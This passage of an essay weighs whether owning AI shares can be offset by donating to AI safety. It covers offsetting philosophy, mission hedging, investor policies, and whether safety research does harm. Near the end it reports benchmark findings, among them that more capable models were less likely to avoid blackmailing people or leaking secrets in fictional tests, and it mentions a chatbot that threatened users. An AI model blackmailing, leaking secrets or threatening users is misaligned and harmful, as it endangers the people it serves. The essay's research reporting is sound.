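In *Axiology, Morality, Law*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2017) replies to Askell's 2016 essay, which concluded that people can at best offset trivial wrongs. Alexander thinks triviality is the wrong test of which wrongs can be offset. He separates axiology, which ranks states of the world as better or worse, from morality, which he treats as a set of workable rules that allow people to trust one another. In his view, people can offset making the world worse but not breaking a moral rule.

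He supports this with two cases. In the first, someone builds a power plant that emits a million tons of carbon a year, but they also prevent 1.1 million tons from being emitted elsewhere. Hardly anyone would object to this. In the second, someone spits in a stranger's face and donates to a fund that stops other people from spitting. The spitting does far less damage than the power plant, but the donation still seems irrelevant.

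Alexander's view also avoids the impossibility result. The five principles concern acts that are wrong unless someone offsets them, but he thinks emitting carbon is not wrong in the strict sense, even without an offset. The offset therefore only has to repair the damage. Owning an index fund breaks no rule that most people recognise, so the saver could offset her stake in the same way.

The answer then depends on which rules a community has, which is a problem because a form of cruelty is no easier to offset in a society that has no rule against it. Alexander accepts that if activists are trying to establish a rule against eating meat, a meat-eater may be undermining them, and that paying to offset the harm to the animals would not make up for this. People who campaign for AI divestment could say something similar about the saver.

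### Offsetting a risk

Nobody can know in advance whom Nikita's flight will harm. Some philosophers therefore think her duty to other people is not to raise their risk. Barry and Cullity, in *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, illustrate this with a lottery that will harm one of a hundred people. Just before someone draws the ball, you shake the bag. There is a 99% chance that this changes who is harmed, but each person's chance of being harmed is still 1%, so you have imposed no risk on anyone. Barry and Cullity think that emitting carbon and offsetting it can be like shaking the bag.

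It matters whose risk the offset lowers. For example, Meg goes boating on a river, and her motor releases a toxin that endangers the people downstream. She also runs an extractor that removes as much toxin as the boat adds, so nobody's risk increases. Greg takes the same trip but runs his extractor in a different river. He endangers one town to protect another, and it is hard to see how he could justify this to the people he endangers.

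Stefánsson (2022) argues in *Should I offset or should I do more good?* that a Sunday drive might cause one storm and the carbon offset might prevent another, which would have hit different people. Because duties of justice are owed to particular people, protecting one person cannot settle what the driver owes another. Barry and Cullity reply that although somebody will very likely suffer who would otherwise have been safe, it doesn't follow that anybody's overall chance of harm has gone up at the time of the drive, and nobody's has. Similarly, pressing the button at a pedestrian crossing changes the timing of many car journeys and so, in the long run, changes who has accidents, but it doesn't raise anybody's overall chance of harm at the time.

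They concede that an offset usually takes effect after the emissions do, but they calculate that this makes little difference. Broome estimated that a lifetime of emissions shortens lives by about six months in total across everyone affected, assuming the carbon stays in the air for more than 1,000 years. If each offset works a year late, about a thousandth of that harm remains, or roughly four hours of lost life. Barry and Cullity (2023) reply to further criticism of the lottery example in *Another Shake of the Bag*. Elson (2024) argues in *Carbon Offsets and Shifting Harms* that moving harms from some people to others need not be unjust, and that nobody can avoid doing it. Mintz-Woo (2024) responds in *Carbon Offsets and Concerns About Shifting Harms* that the delay can raise the risk, and that not emitting is a defensible default in any case.

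Restoring everyone's prospects may not be enough to make an act permissible. John and colleagues describe Carolina, a mercenary who fires several rounds almost straight up so that they will come down on a crowd of civilians about 30 seconds later. She then regrets this and throws her bulletproof vest into the crowd. She can't tell who will put it on, so it lowers each person's risk by as much as her bullets raised it, but she has still done something terrible. In *No Special Morality for Carbon Emitting*, Hill describes a similar case involving a gun with a switch that dissolves other people's bullets in mid-air. Someone who fires the gun recklessly near a crowd, but uses the switch to save one person for each one he kills, should have flipped the switch without shooting. Hill thinks Meg is in the wrong too, because she could have run the extractor and found another way to enjoy herself.

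#### Removing a danger or stopping someone else

Barry and Cullity also care about how an offset lowers the risk. *Sequestering* removes existing dangerous material, as Meg's extractor does. *Forestalling* stops someone else from adding more. For example, if a boater pays his neighbour Ned to cancel a trip and then goes out himself, the river is no dirtier than it would have been, but the boater has only replaced Ned's pollution with his own. Barry and Cullity think he gets no credit for that.

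In *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, Berkey (2024) agrees that the boater shouldn't benefit from Ned's bad intentions, but thinks a ban on forestalling goes too far. Suppose the river already holds 1,000 units of toxin, and the boater and Ned would each add 100. The boater can extract 100 units for $100 or pay Ned $50 to stay home. If he spends $100 extracting 100 units, the river ends up with 1,100 units. If he pays Ned $50 and spends $50 extracting 50 units, it ends up with 1,050. The people downstream would much prefer the second plan, but Barry and Cullity's view permits only the first.

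Berkey proposes that the boater must spend at least what it would cost to remove all his own pollution, and must choose whatever mix of methods lowers the risk most. If no extractor exists, he may not go boating, even if he could buy off Ned cheaply. Berkey adds that carbon offsets are cheap partly because so few people buy them. Someone who pays the low price benefits from other people's failure to pay, so she should spend what an offset would cost if everyone who ought to buy one did.

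### Where a gift to AI safety fits

In the earlier illustration, the saver's stake led to $300 of extra AI spending and raised the chance of human extinction by 3 in a trillion. Suppose she makes a donation that lowers it by the same amount, leaving aside whether such gifts help. Both changes affect everyone alive, so each person's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe is the same as if she had sold her AI shares and given nothing. Marvin's donation gave the family in his house no such protection.

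A donation to AI safety also has an advantage over a carbon offset. Stefánsson's objection applies when the storm that emissions cause and the storm that the offset prevents would hit different people. An AI catastrophe that the investment helps to cause would kill the same people as one that the donation prevents, because either would kill everyone. So nobody can complain that the investor endangered them to protect someone else.

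This is still not quite like catching the brick, because the saver's shares help to pay for a data centre, while her gift may pay researchers who never study any model trained there. Her shares could cause a disaster that her gift did nothing to stop. In *Offsetting Harm*, Deigan (2021) gives a reason to think this gap doesn't matter. In his example, a machine is about to give someone an electric shock, which will be more painful the more weight there is on a scale. A bystander puts a red one-pound weight on the scale and takes a blue one off. The red weight adds to the pain just as the others do, but the victim has no complaint, because the bystander has made the shock no worse overall. The victim would have a complaint if the bystander stopped the machine and then personally shocked him at the same voltage. Deigan concludes that a person's net contribution to any one harm must not be positive,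 and that preventing a separate harm does not count.

Whether the investment and the donation affect the same risk depends on how AI might go wrong. If the danger is that companies build more capable models faster than anyone learns to control them, AI spending widens that gap and safety research narrows it, so the donation can counteract the investment. If the danger comes mainly from one reckless company that the investor part-owns, a donation that makes some other company more careful looks more like preventing one harm while contributing to another.

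Most safety research resembles sequestering, since it makes models less dangerous without stopping anyone from building them. Campaigning for limits on AI companies is closer to buying off Ned, so on Barry and Cullity's view it would earn the saver little or no credit. Berkey's rule is more useful here. If research could cancel her share of the risk for $40 and a campaign could do it for $10, she should spend at least $40 on whichever mix of the two lowers the risk most. If no research could cancel her share, she could not offset the stake by campaigning.

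Hill's objection is harder to answer. He thinks a lifetime of ordinary carbon emissions is permissible even without offsets, because avoiding them would mean giving up driving, flying and much else to prevent a small harm. The saver can sell her first few thousand dollars' worth of AI shares at almost no cost, so she has a weaker excuse for keeping those shares than a driver has for driving.

The harm also isn't clearly too small to matter. On the same illustrative figures, the stake causes 0.024 expected deaths, or about a year of lost life if each victim had 40 years left. Barry and Cullity calculate that 50 years of driving in the United States takes about 80 hours of life from pedestrians under 20, who are only some of the people cars kill. The saver's figure is about a hundred times larger. That figure rests on a guess about how dangerous AI spending is, but someone who accepts the guess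 can't dismiss the stake as an everyday risk.

A saver who chooses her donation well can thus answer the objection that she has put people in more danger, but critics can still object that she could have donated the money and sold the shares too. Baras (2022), in *Carbon Offsetting*, likewise denies that emitting and offsetting is morally equivalent to never emitting. How much the objection to keeping the shares matters depends on how much she would lose by selling them.

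### Late gifts, other risks and gifts already promised

A donation can take effect too late to offset all of the risk. Delay hardly matters for carbon, which does its damage over many centuries, but AI could do most of its damage within a few years. If the risk from a dollar of AI spending is spread evenly over ten years, a donation that takes effect one year late comes too late for a tenth of it, and if the risk is spread over two years, it comes too late for half. Giving more later does not fully solve the problem, because someone who dies of old age in the meantime has borne the extra risk and gets none of the protection. As in Greg's case, the people put at risk are then partly different from the people who benefit. Tank argues in *Offsetting and past emissions* that even for carbon, people who have emitted in the past can never fully stop doing harm.

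The employee is more exposed to this problem than the saver. She probably has to wait for her lock-up to end before she can give most of her stock, and the research she funds might then take years to produce anything. She could give cash sooner, or give before the harm occurs. Stefánsson considers a baby who offsets a lifetime of emissions before making any, and argues that the baby may still grow up to harm people the offset never protected. That objection is much weaker against a gift that makes everyone safer from the start.

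Other gifts reduce a different AI risk from the one the stake increases. If the saver worries about extinction but donates to a group that fights AI-assisted fraud, she mainly helps likely fraud victims, while everyone else bears the added danger. If she funds defences against AI-designed diseases, everyone could benefit. Each person's overall chance of an early death might return to its earlier level, even though the risk of losing control of AI remained higher. That would satisfy someone who cares only about each person's total risk. Deigan would not count it as an offset, because the saver still adds to one of the harms on net. Askell doubts that a gift's similarity to the harm matters in itself, at least for people who judge acts by the harm they do. If an offset is justified because it makes the world better overall, a $30 gift to a charity for humans can make up for eating a steak as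 well as a $50 gift to a charity for animals.

The reverse mismatch also occurs. AI companies can contribute to harms with particular victims, such as a pensioner who loses her savings to an AI-written scam. A donation to reduce extinction risk makes her a little safer, but it does not compensate her for the theft. Stefánsson concludes from failures like this that people should simply give wherever the money does the most good. Maheshwari (2022), in *Why I Should Still Offset Rather Than Do More Good*, replies that a person still has a stronger reason to offset than to do more good when offsetting meets some of the duties she owes to others.

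For Askell, an offset has to be something the person would not otherwise have done, so a gift that the donor would have made anyway offsets nothing. Combined with Foerster's second condition, this leaves only a narrow set of cases, in which the donor could have given without keeping the stake but would not have done so. Gifts that the donor already owes don't count either. In another of Barry and Cullity's boating cases, which Berkey discusses, the people downstream pay a man to remove 100 units of toxin. He removes them, then goes boating and puts 100 units back. He can't claim the removal as an offset, because he had already sold it to them.

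An employee who promised $1 million of stock to safety charities before she thought about offsetting is in much the same position, and would have to give more than she promised. It would also matter if the stock were her only means of giving. John and colleagues doubt that a gift counts as an offset when the harmful act itself supplies the money, and suggest that the person is instead choosing the lesser evil. But the employee already owns her shares and can sell them and donate the proceeds once the lock-up ends, so she does not need to keep the stake to give.

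## Offsetting compared with investing to give and with hedging

The employee could sell her stake when the lock-up ends and donate the proceeds, but she might do more good by waiting. Her shares gained 46% in the two weeks after the offering, and if she expects them to keep rising, she could hold them and donate more later. Many people who own AI shares and fund AI safety reason this way. They act as an offsetter would, but their aim is to have more to donate.

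### Three aims

An offsetter wants to cancel the harm her stake does. Someone investing to give wants to donate as much as possible in total, so she holds an asset whose returns will pay for larger donations later. A mission hedger holds assets that gain value when donations are most needed, which for a donor worried about AI is when AI advances quickly.

These aims can lead to very different donations. Suppose the saver's $30,000 of AI shares causes $300 of extra AI spending, and a charity can reduce AI spending by $50 for each dollar it receives. To offset the extra spending, she would need to donate $6, or somewhat more to allow for the chance that the gift backfires. If she were investing to give and the shares rose by 10%, she would plan to donate the whole $3,000 gain.

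| Aim | How much to give | If AI shares fall by half |
|---|---|---|
| Offset the stake | Enough to cancel the extra harm, whatever the shares earn | She still owes for the AI spending her stake has already supported |
| Invest to give | Everything she has set aside, including the gains | She has half as much to give, and keeps the shares only if she still expects them to beat other investments |
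| Hedge | Whatever the shares are worth, mostly when AI speeds up | She gives less, which is fine if AI has slowed down and bad if it hasn't |

Offsetting can at most make it acceptable to keep AI shares, whereas investing to give and hedging are reasons to own them. Those reasons help answer the objection that the owner could have sold her shares and donated just as much. If AI shares beat other investments, selling them leaves her with less to donate. But the extra money then depends on keeping the shares, so it fails Foerster's condition that the good act must be possible without the bad one. As with the rescuer who steps on a man's foot, the good she does may justify keeping the shares, but it doesn't offset keeping them.

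Waiting can also reduce the good a donation does. If the shares return 10% a year but a dollar of safety funding does 15% less good each year, a donor who waits one year does 1.10 × 0.85 = 0.935 times as much good as by giving now. Donations could lose value that quickly if companies and governments are about to make the important decisions, or if a lot of other funding is about to arrive. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the founders' pledge in October at Anthropic's latest private share price, and that value had roughly doubled by early December. If even a few per cent of the pledged money goes to AI safety, it could pay for the best projects before many smaller donors have sold their shares.

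### Zabel's objection

Claire Zabel argues that offsetting conflicts with effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and time. An offsetter bases the amount she gives on her own conduct, when she should base it on what she can afford and what charities need. The saver could stop at $6 even if she could comfortably give $3,000 and a safety group badly needed the money. Much of the world's suffering is also nobody's fault, and Zabel thinks people who concentrate on undoing their own harm will tend to overlook it.

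Zabel also finds the choice of cause arbitrary. Someone who buys milk from a badly treated cow could try to help that cow, cows in general, or all farmed animals. Most offsetters choose something like helping all farmed animals, but she sees no good reason to prefer that to giving to whichever charity does the most good. She makes a partial exception for carbon, since removing one molecule of carbon dioxide is as good as removing another.

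Maheshwari holds that an offsetter owes something to the people she has endangered. If so, the choice to donate to AI safety work is less arbitrary, because a gift to a malaria charity would leave most of those people at the higher risk. This argument will persuade only those who think a person has a special duty to deal with harm she has caused.

Scott Alexander replied more practically that offsets need not compete with charity. Someone who gives 10% of her income to the most effective charities can spend the other 90% as she likes, and an offset is at least as good a use of that money as a new bike. Suppose a man who pays $5 to offset the meat he eats hears Zabel's argument and stops paying. He will probably spend the money on ice cream and feel a bit guilty, and the animals will be worse off. Alexander compares offsetting to vegetarianism and tipping waiters, which people do out of personal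 morality, not because they have found the best use of their money.

A limited duty can also be easier to keep up. Two people in the same discussion had tried to weigh every purchase against a donation. This worked well for one. The other called it a disaster, because buying food always made them think that someone else needed it more. They preferred to give a fixed percentage, which was easier than constantly asking which expenses were necessary.

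Zabel accepts that offsetting is better than nothing and may sometimes be the most one can ask of people. Her position is largely compatible with Alexander's. She objects to promoting offsets as a way of doing the most good, while he defends paying for them with money that would not otherwise have gone to charity. On either view, the saver's $6 does no harm unless she counts it as her giving for the year.

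### Tallinn's policy

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, has combined AI investment with AI safety funding on a very large scale. His early stake in Anthropic has made him a billionaire, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026). In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, he said he had wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". By then he thought this plan had failed, because Anthropic and other companies he had funded would not sign a public letter calling for a six-month pause in AI research. He had also worried from the start that creating Anthropic would add another competitor and speed up development.

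Tallinn has since described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He gives three reasons:

- Prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so ordinary venture capitalists would probably have funded Anthropic without him.
- The richer he is, the more he gives.
- His donations are more needed if AI advances faster.

The first reason contradicts premise 1, that the stake adds to a harm. The second is investing to give, and the third is mission hedging. None of them requires his donations to cancel any harm his investments do, so his policy is not really offsetting, though it looks like it from outside.

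One critic replied that Anthropic would have struggled to get started if both Tallinn and Moskovitz had refused to invest, particularly if other people worried about AI had also withheld their support. Tallinn thinks the company would have raised as much anyway, perhaps on better terms, though he accepts that well-known safety-minded investors may have helped it recruit. He also concedes that the criticism is fair if the question is what policy all investors like him should follow, rather than what difference his own investment made.

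Tallinn also admits that his policy works badly if very powerful AI arrives soon, because stakes in private companies are hard to sell. That difficulty and cryptocurrency prices have already held back his giving. Anthropic's listing should make his shares in it easier to sell once any lock-up ends. Grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which cover about half of his philanthropy, grew from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. He agrees that it is an open question whether the safety work he funded has made up for the AI development he helped to start. He says that uncertainty about whether a grant would do more good than harm comes up repeatedly in the fund advisers' debates.

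Early investors can also be motivated by influence over the company, which the saver doesn't have. Tallinn pressed for a safety researcher he trusted to join Anthropic's board, and Moskovitz sat in on board meetings as a nonvoting observer. *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes Moskovitz's statement that he and Tuna invested "to promote safety, not racing". He now thinks Anthropic and its rivals should slow down, which suggests that his influence had limits.

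### A calculation in favour of holding Nvidia

In a 2026 forum discussion, an employee of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argued that investing in technology companies and donating is far better than avoiding them. The calculation measures both the harm and the benefit in dollars of AI spending, so it doesn't need an estimate of how dangerous that spending is:

1. Nvidia will probably spend $2 trillion on the AI build-out over the next couple of years, or perhaps $1 trillion if there is a pause in AI development. A pause would therefore cut spending by $1 trillion.
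2. If AI comes to look unacceptably dangerous, METR has at least a 2.5% chance of contributing substantially to a pause.
3. METR's contribution would account for 10% of the result. Its expected effect is then $1 trillion × 0.025 × 0.1 = $2.5 billion less AI spending.
4. Another $50 million would double METR's effect, so each dollar donated cuts AI spending by $50.
5. If someone invests $5 billion in Nvidia and half of it goes into the build-out, AI spending rises by $2.5 billion.
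6. A $50 million donation would cancel that. This is 1% of $5 billion, so the investor comes out ahead if Nvidia beats her alternative investment by more than 1% and she donates the difference.

Nvidia had outperformed the S&P 500 by about 500% over the previous five years, so the METR employee concluded that investing and donating passes the test by more than a factor of 100.

Step 5 greatly overstates the investor's effect on AI spending. A pass-through of 0.01 is plausible for existing shares. At that rate, $5 billion of purchases would add only $50 million of AI spending, which a $1 million donation would cancel. The required extra return would then drop from 1% to 0.02%.

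Steps 2 to 4 are much less certain. The 2.5% applies only if AI comes to look unacceptably dangerous, and the calculation leaves out the chance of that happening. If the chance is 20%, each dollar cuts AI spending by $10 instead of $50, and the required extra return rises to 5%. The 2.5% and the 10% are also a METR employee's guesses about METR. The employee acknowledged the possible bias and suggested that a dozen other safety nonprofits might be better choices.

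The claim about the factor of 100 can't be right as it stands. An extra 500% on $5 billion is $25 billion. If each of those dollars reduced AI spending by $50, the total reduction would be $1.25 trillion, more than a complete pause would achieve. METR has about 35 employees and could not use nearly that much money. The 50-to-1 ratio might hold for the first few million dollars, but not for the whole $25 billion.

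Nvidia's past returns are also a poor guide to its future ones, because today's share price already reflects what investors expect the company to earn. Someone who expects Nvidia to do no better than the market should not expect holding it to give her more to donate. The calculation is a stronger argument for donating than for holding AI shares. If a dollar given to METR really does cut AI spending by $50, she should probably donate some of her $5 billion immediately, whatever she thinks of Nvidia.

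#### The reply about lobbying

The person who started the discussion replied that AI companies can also get large effects from lobbying. Each dollar spent lobbying against a pause might add $20 of expected AI spending. If Nvidia put 5% of the investor's $2.5 billion into such lobbying, that $125 million would add another $2.5 billion of AI spending and roughly double the return she needs, to 2%. The same person saw no reason why lobbying for a pause should achieve more per dollar than lobbying against one. If so, a charity that only lobbies might have little advantage over the company.

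That symmetry is doubtful, because the charity spends the whole donation on its campaign, while the company spends most of its money on other things. If lobbying were as profitable for Nvidia as assumed in the reply, the company would already be doing nearly as much of it as it could use, and one investor's money would barely change the amount. The objection is stronger when applied to the donation itself. If a campaign for a pause grows, AI companies may spend more to oppose it, and the donor has to subtract the effect of that extra spending from the good her gift does.

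### How mission hedging works

*Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (Roth Tran, 2017) introduced mission hedging with a model of a foundation that wants to reduce a harmful activity. The foundation invests its money, an event changes both the level of the activity and the value of the investments, and the foundation then spends everything it has on fighting the activity. AEA's *Mission insurance* (2019) illustrates this with an anti-smoking foundation that buys tobacco shares. If the tobacco company gets advertising laws weakened, its share price rises and the foundation has more money to fight smoking. If the company goes out of business, the foundation loses its investment but no longer needs the money.

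Mission hedging only makes sense if a donated dollar does more good when the problem is worse. Roth Tran gives two ways this can happen. The damage may grow faster than the activity, as with habitat loss, where destroying the last patch does far more harm than destroying the first. Or the remedy's effect may grow in proportion to the problem. For example, an advertising campaign that persuades a fixed fraction of smokers to quit helps more people when there are more smokers.

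Suppose a donor has $1,000 to invest for a year and then give to AI safety work. Fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and a donated dollar does three units of good if progress is fast but only one if it is slow:

| | Fast progress | Slow progress | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money from a diversified fund | $1,100 | $1,100 | $1,100 |
| Money from AI shares | $1,500 | $600 | $1,050 |
| Good done with the diversified fund | 3,300 | 1,100 | 2,200 |
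| Good done with AI shares | 4,500 | 600 | 2,550 |

The AI shares earn $50 less on average but do 350 more units of good. Roth Tran's model splits this difference into two parts:

gain from hedging = V × R + C

V is the average good a dollar does, R is the difference in average returns, and C is the covariance between the good a dollar does and the difference in returns. C is positive when AI shares do best in the situations where donations matter most. Here V is 2, R is −$50 and C is 450, so the gain is −100 + 450 = 350. A donor who was investing to give and ignored when the money would arrive would look only at R and choose the diversified fund.

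With these returns, hedging with AI shares does at least as much good as holding the fund if a dollar does at least 25% more good when progress is fast than when it is slow. That is plausible if faster progress leaves less time for somebody else to make the same safety discovery later. But progress could also be so fast that research funded with the gains comes too late to help, as Tallinn concedes about his policy. If a dollar did one unit of good with fast progress and three with slow, the AI shares would do only 1,650 units of good on average, compared with 2,200 for the fund.

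Roth Tran also acknowledges that buying the shares could make the harm worse, in which case selling them may be better. She suggests that an anti-smoking foundation could instead invest in a company that makes medical devices for smokers' illnesses. A donor worried about AI could look for companies that profit from AI without building it, though their shares would probably follow AI progress less closely.

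### Whether AI shares are a good hedge

*Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress*, a 2022 essay, tests the idea on past data. From 2008 to 2021, improvements in AI test scores had a correlation of only 0.17 with semiconductor shares, slightly above the 0.15 correlation with the S&P 500. The essay assumes that a carefully chosen set of shares could reach a correlation of at most 0.5.

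The essay then compares hedging with borrowing money to buy more of a diversified portfolio, which is hard to beat because it earns a higher return for the same risk. To do better than a portfolio of global shares and bonds, hedging needs a correlation of 0.25 if AI progress typically varies by 20 percentage points a year, or 0.5 if progress varies by 10 points. Hedging does worse than a more ambitious portfolio even under optimistic assumptions. The essay gives a 70% probability that AI safety donors should not shift more money into mission hedging.

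The case for hedging may be stronger now than in 2022, when AI was a small part of what companies like Google did and no company like Anthropic was listed. AI now accounts for much more of these companies' spending and value, so their shares should follow its progress more closely. The essay also accepts that donors who can't borrow to invest should probably hedge a little. The saver may be one of them, but about half of her index fund is in AI-related companies, so she already has a hedge.

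People often confuse hedging with investing in AI because they believe the market underestimates it. Someone who holds AI shares because she expects them to beat other shares is investing to give. She should sell when she stops expecting this, whereas a hedger might keep the shares even if she expects them to return less than others.

### If AI shares crash

A hedger's plan allows for a crash caused by slower AI progress. In the example, she then has only $600 to give, but each dollar matters less. Her plan fails if the shares crash while AI keeps advancing. Nvidia's shares lost more than half their value during 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. Higher interest rates or trouble with AI companies' debts could cause a similar fall without making the technology less dangerous.

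Suppose the AI shares end the year at $600 instead of $1,500 in some of the fast-progress cases. The donor then does 1,800 units of good, compared with 3,300 if she had held the diversified fund. If this happens in more than about a quarter of the fast-progress cases, the fund is the better choice overall. The tobacco example doesn't show this problem, because bankrupt tobacco companies sell no cigarettes, while the rivals of a bankrupt AI company can hire its researchers and buy its chips.

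Other donors' holdings make the problem worse. Tallinn, Anthropic's founders and many of its employees have more to give when AI shares rise, so safety groups may already have plenty of money when progress is fast and share prices are high. In a crash, these donors would all have less to give, and an extra dollar would do more good than usual. A small donor might therefore help most by holding assets other than AI shares, so that she can still give after a crash.

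An offsetter owes the same amount even if her investment loses money, because Anthropic keeps what it raised in November whatever happens to the share price afterwards. Promising to give away a percentage of her shares is therefore a poor way to offset, since a crash would shrink the gift without reducing the harm already done. She would do better to work out the amount and pay it early in cash, which should be easy for the saver.

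The employee has the worst hedge of anyone here, because her savings and her salary both depend on one company. A rival could overtake it and wipe out most of her $5 million without slowing AI progress. If she wants to hedge, she should spread the money across several AI companies once she is free to sell.

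## Whether AI safety organisations do more good than harm

An offsetter can work out what she owes and pay it early in cash, but her donation offsets her investment only if it makes AI less dangerous, as Premise 3 requires. Some critics, including several who have spent years in the field, think safety work has done more harm than good.

Much of the argument is about whether the field has been good for the world over its whole history, but the saver needs to know what another $1,000 would do now. Past mistakes matter to her only if her donation might pay for something similar.

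### Safety methods that improve products

The longest-running dispute is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of a model's answers and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second one rates highly. Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He wanted models to do what people intend, and saw RLHF as a first step towards harder methods, in which AI systems help people judge work they couldn't check alone.

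RLHF also makes a chatbot much easier to sell. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 set off a rush of investment in AI. In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, estimated that ChatGPT had caused about $10 billion of extra investment, and he attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. Christiano first called the $10 billion unreasonable, but he was willing to accept it after Habryka explained that he estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which makes the increase 2% to 5%.

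They still disagreed about how much the release had sped up AI. Christiano guessed that it brought very powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka put it at 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money went into unusually dangerous research and might have started a race between Google and Microsoft. If each lost week of preparation raises the chance of catastrophe by 0.02 percentage points, the release raised it by 0.02 to 0.08 points on Christiano's estimate and 0.16 to 0.32 on Habryka's. RLHF did more good than harm if the safety research built on it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than RLHF's share of that increase.

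That share depends on what OpenAI would have done without RLHF. Christiano thinks that training on examples of good conversations would have worked nearly as well, and that somebody would have developed RLHF soon anyway. Habryka replied by citing Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot released in early 2023 that became known for threatening its users. If one outside observer guessed correctly, Microsoft had spent months training Sydney with the next best method, and the result was not good enough to sell. This is a single case that depends on a guess, and Microsoft's haste could also explain the result, but it gives some reason to think that RLHF mattered more than Christiano thinks.

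Christiano also argues that safety researchers are a small part of the AI workforce and are not trying to speed up progress, so they probably cause only a small share of it. He guesses that his own work at OpenAI brought powerful AI forward by a few days. But he concedes that researchers could have waited, because most of the methods meant to build on RLHF did not work well on the models of the time.

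A donor can avoid much of this problem by not funding methods that companies would want for their products. Funding such a method achieves little if a company would develop it anyway, and may give the company a better product sooner if it wouldn't.

### Money and staff for new AI companies

People worried about AI helped start three of the leading AI companies. Campos and Schiff recount in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that DeepMind's founders met their first investor, Peter Thiel, through Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose institute was among the first to work on extinction risk from AI. Dario Amodei led OpenAI's safety team before leaving to start Anthropic.

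Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave OpenAI $30 million over three years. According to Open Philanthropy (2017), its director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance with one other member. The foundation expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from how OpenAI used the money.

Critics say the grant helped OpenAI speed up AI development. Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for it, defended it in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*. He said Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, had invited the foundation to join in and would have been content if it had declined. The grant was only 3% of the $1 billion in donations that OpenAI's backers had announced in 2015.

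Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that, since OpenAI did not need the money, it was probably after the foundation's approval. By his count, the grant was larger than all of the foundation's other AI safety grants combined, so other funders and researchers had good reason to see OpenAI as a safety project.

The board seat gave the foundation no lasting control. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at the foundation, joined that year. She lost her seat in November 2023, after the board dismissed Altman and then had to take him back.

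Moskovitz's defence also weakens the original case for the grant. If OpenAI could easily do without the foundation, the grant hardly sped OpenAI up, but it also gave the foundation little bargaining power. The grant probably had only a small effect on OpenAI's pace and safety. Its effect on OpenAI's reputation may have been larger, but nobody has a good way to measure it.

Tallinn and his critic disagree in the same way about Anthropic, though the potential harm is larger because safety-minded investors backed a new competitor from the start. A large funder might again have to decide whether to back such a company, but the saver almost certainly won't, since her gift to a research charity does not finance an AI company.

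### Safety research as a source of credibility

Safety research can also do harm by making a company look more careful than it is. If a company publishes impressive safety results, regulators may leave it alone, and talented people who would otherwise have stayed away may join. One safety researcher at OpenAI thinks the average safety project inside AI companies is probably harmful, though some projects help. Others reply that if people who worry about AI refuse these jobs, companies will hire people who don't worry about it, and fewer employees will be willing to report dangerous behaviour.

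Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, studied the related problem of presenting gains in general ability as gains in safety. They scored 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability in subjects such as mathematics, logic and medicine. They then combined each model's results into a single capability score, weighting the tests to separate the models as much as possible. This score captured about 71% of the variation in the test results.

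Ren and colleagues then compared the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings match exactly, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. The tests of general ability correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. The researchers treated anything below 40% as low.

| What the safety test covers | Test | Correlation with capability |
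|---|---|---|
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Recognising what is ethical | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Hard questions for research on supervising stronger models | GPQA | 77.7% |
| | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Coping with text designed to confuse a model | Three tests | 45.8% to 81.5% |
| Matching confidence to accuracy | Brier score | 95.5% |
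| | RMS calibration error | 20.1% |
| Avoiding social bias | Three tests | −37.3% to 33.2% |
| Resisting attempts to get round safeguards | Three tests | −42.8% to −28.4% |
| Avoiding harmful choices in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | Three tests | −87.5% to −81.1% |

On every test, a higher score means safer behaviour. Scores on about half the tests mostly tracked general ability, so a company could improve them just by building a larger model. On the tests where scores had a strongly negative correlation with general ability, more capable models did worse.

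The two measures of confidence show how this can happen. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. The Brier score, where lower is better, adds a term for accuracy, which is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the first model and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the second. The second model looks safer on the Brier score only because it is more accurate.

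If scores on a safety test correlate highly with general capability across models, larger models will probably score better even without research on the problem it tests, so a grant to raise the score may achieve little. This does not mean that the research does harm. A researcher can also make one model more truthful without making it more capable, which a comparison across different models would miss. A low correlation does not show that a test measures anything important.

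Later work on AI agents found a less regular pattern. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Models with more general knowledge completed more customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60, on a scale from −1 to 1). But they were somewhat less likely to avoid blackmailing people or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios (−0.44), and their general knowledge had almost no relation to how well they refused harmful requests (0.08). When the researchers added more models, the last two correlations moved to −0.16 and 0.34, though the changes could be due to chance.

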